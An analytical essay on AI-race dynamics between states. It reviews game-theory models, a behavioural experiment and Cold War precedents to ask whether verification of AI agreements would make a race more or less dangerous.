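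It's hard to say how decisive the AI race is, meaning how reliably the better-equipped country would win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and the route is clear, and not very decisive when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. AI development involves both. The better-equipped country should usually win if progress comes mainly from adding chips to known methods, but if progress depends on a new method, a country with far fewer chips might find it first.

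### Seeing what a rival does

Both models deal with information about a rival's capability. Inspectors checking an agreement would mainly look at the rival's conduct, such as whether it had stopped a forbidden training run. Two recent papers suggest that information about conduct usually helps.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a company's profits, but it also risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits forever. The risk lasts until both have stopped. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

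They then add a delay before a company discovers that its rival has stopped. A long delay makes stopping first unattractive, because the rival keeps advancing in the meantime. In their numerical example, the companies can keep racing indefinitely if the average delay is more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster. With shorter delays, both always stop eventually.

Faster detection can backfire when trust is very low. Suppose each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the detection delay is three times the average wait for a disaster, the companies can still stop together on an agreed date. If the delay equals the average wait, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If the delay is less than about 0.56 times the average wait, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow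 quickly.

The paper's formulas produce this reversal in the example only if each company puts the chance at between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection only helps. The numbers depend on the example, and nobody knows what chance Washington and Beijing would give each other. Still, the case for slower or vaguer monitoring seems to apply to a narrow range of distrust.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of that research. The companies can avoid the danger by "pacing", or developing AI no faster than safety research advances. But each company can see the other's internal models only when those models are deployed, after a fixed delay.

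The delay gives a cheat time to build a lead. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a company that cheats for six months before its rival can notice gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Whether the threat of retaliation can prevent this depends on the risk:

- When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race however short the delay is.
- At intermediate risk, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.
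- When the risk is high, they can sustain pacing with any delay.

The tolerable delay can change quickly within the intermediate range. With the profit and discounting figures from one of the paper's examples, and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety research, raising that risk by half makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

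But mutual racing is possible at every delay, even when pacing is too. Seeing internal models earlier can therefore make restraint workable without guaranteeing it. Both papers also assume that the players want profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China. A government that feared domination by its rival might accept more risk than a company would.

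### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave in a race, using the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

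Participants who won or tied risked a setback, and choosing Unsafe more often raised that risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a participant who chose Unsafe half the time faced half their group's maximum.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

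The clearest other pattern, across 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, was imitation. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, each step a participant was behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. That effect was barely significant at the usual threshold, and it was not significant when the researchers left first-round choices out of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

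The experiment also doesn't test whether information makes a race more dangerous, since every group knew the opponent's position. Participants put only themselves at risk, so a reckless one couldn't cause a disaster for both. The results do give some reason to think that seeing a rival take risks matters more than seeing its exact position. If people in governments react similarly, proof that a rival is being careful could be more useful than a precise measure of its lead.

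### The missile gap

The race for long-range missiles between 1957 and 1961 shows that a country may build weapons faster if it wrongly believes it is behind. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev's government hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete, but the Americans built missiles faster instead.

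American spy satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and the images did much to correct the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental ballistic missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

This is good evidence that a false belief about standing can intensify a race. It also shows that a state can suffer from looking stronger than it is. Soviet secrecy protected Khrushchev's bluff, but the bluff helped cause an American buildup that left his country further behind.

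The case is much weaker evidence that correcting a false belief stops a race. By 1965, four years after learning the truth, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. Plans, contracts and political promises may have kept the buildup going, or American leaders may have wanted a large lead. The buildup might have been larger without the satellites, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

The photographs also came from spying, not from an inspection both sides had agreed to. They support the claim that better outside information can correct a dangerous mistake, but they don't show that formal verification was necessary. Counting missiles in the open from space is also easier than assessing the abilities of an unreleased AI model.

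### Does verification do little harm if standing is already known?

Those who think that verification would do little harm because secrecy is already lost rely on four premises:

- Rivals already know who is ahead.
- Inspection would therefore tell them little that is new about standing.
- Information that rivals already have can't make the race more dangerous.
- Nothing else that inspectors learn would make it more dangerous either.

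There is strong evidence that rivals already know who is ahead in computing power. Smuggling makes the size of the American lead uncertain, but a more exact figure wouldn't show that the race is close.

For internal models, the premise is much weaker. Released Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but outsiders don't know how far apart the unreleased ones are. Companies' disclosures may also be misleading. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two companies working on a project that may prove impossible. In the model, a company announces an early breakthrough but hides a later one, hoping that its rival will give up. If AI developers behave similarly, a rival's silence could mean either that it has failed or that it is hiding a success.

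The race is therefore closest in the area outsiders know least about. If inspectors reported that two countries' best internal models were nearly equal, they could create the situation that Armstrong and colleagues fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that racing is most attractive when states are nearly level. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level, both race unless they consider a loss of control extremely harmful.

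A close race is not more dangerous in every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile, perhaps because a desperate laggard has less to lose than one that is almost level.

Inspection would come with an agreement, which is a better answer to the worry about close races. Armstrong and colleagues model teams that face no limits, but under an agreement, a state that learned it was close behind couldn't start a forbidden training run without risking detection. The danger would return if the agreement collapsed, because both states would still know how close they were. That is a good reason to let inspectors check compliance with training limits without comparing the two countries'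 best models.

How much new information inspections would reveal depends on which country is being inspected. Outsiders can see less of China's computing power than of America's, so Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from equal inspections. The race models offer little guidance here because they assume that both sides are equally well informed.

Unequal visibility could make an agreement unattractive to China even if the extra information did no harm to the world as a whole. But if Washington is overestimating Chinese progress, China might gain from showing that it is further behind, just as Khrushchev might have gained from showing Soviet weakness. Beijing would have to value American restraint more than a reputation for strength, which Khrushchev didn't. An agreement could reduce the imbalance by requiring both countries to prove the same facts about compliance instead of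 handing over the same records.

New information can also make a race more dangerous by correcting a leader's mistaken belief that it is far ahead. In the earlier example of two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, a leader with this belief chooses complete safety. The laggard, which knows the true gap, wins with a safety level just under 0.9, so the risk of disaster is only about 10%, compared with 90% when both teams know how close they are.

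No government would choose to stay wrong on those terms, and a leak or a sudden release could correct its mistake anyway, at a much worse time and with no agreement in place. Overestimating a rival has also done harm. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Inspection is therefore most likely to calm a race when a country is overestimating its rival, and to intensify one when it is underestimating its rival.

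Information that a government already has may still do harm if inspectors make it official. A president who knows that China is catching up can keep the estimate quiet. Once both governments have confirmed the estimate, opponents at home can demand a response, and each government knows that the other is under the same pressure.

The launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 is a partial example. American leaders already knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite program, and President Eisenhower made speed a priority in the American program only after the launch. The United States put up its first satellite four months later. But the Americans had also underestimated Soviet progress, so Sputnik gave them new information as well as a public embarrassment, and it is unclear how much of the reaction came from publicity alone.

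Official confirmation can also help rivals stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company can stop safely because it knows that its rival will see it stop and respond. A private guess that the rival is complying wouldn't give the same assurance. The effect depends on which fact becomes common knowledge. Confirming that both sides are complying should make restraint easier, but confirming that they are almost level could make it harder. Governments could publish whether both sides are complying and keep how close they are confidential, or never measure it.

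The weakest of the premises is that standing is the only dangerous thing inspectors might reveal. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control monitoring thorough enough to assure one side of compliance may also leave the other side open to attack. Each agreement needs a minimum level of transparency to make cheating hard, and each state has a maximum it can accept without endangering itself. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to a race.

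Public knowledge of who is ahead does not solve that problem. Everyone may know that the United States has more chips than China without knowing which Chinese substation supplies the most important site. Information about timing can be just as sensitive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country might go to war to stop a rival from building AI that it expects to be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a rival's estimated time to finish a weapon predicts a preventive attack better than the existence of its program does. An inspection record that showed when a new AI system would be ready could therefore be more dangerous than a ranking everyone already knew.

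The best way to limit the risk of exposure is to reduce the minimum an inspection must reveal, using checks that confirm compliance without showing a site's layout or schedule. Most of those checks aren't ready. For now, the risk of exposure is a better reason for caution about inspection than the fear that it would show who is ahead.
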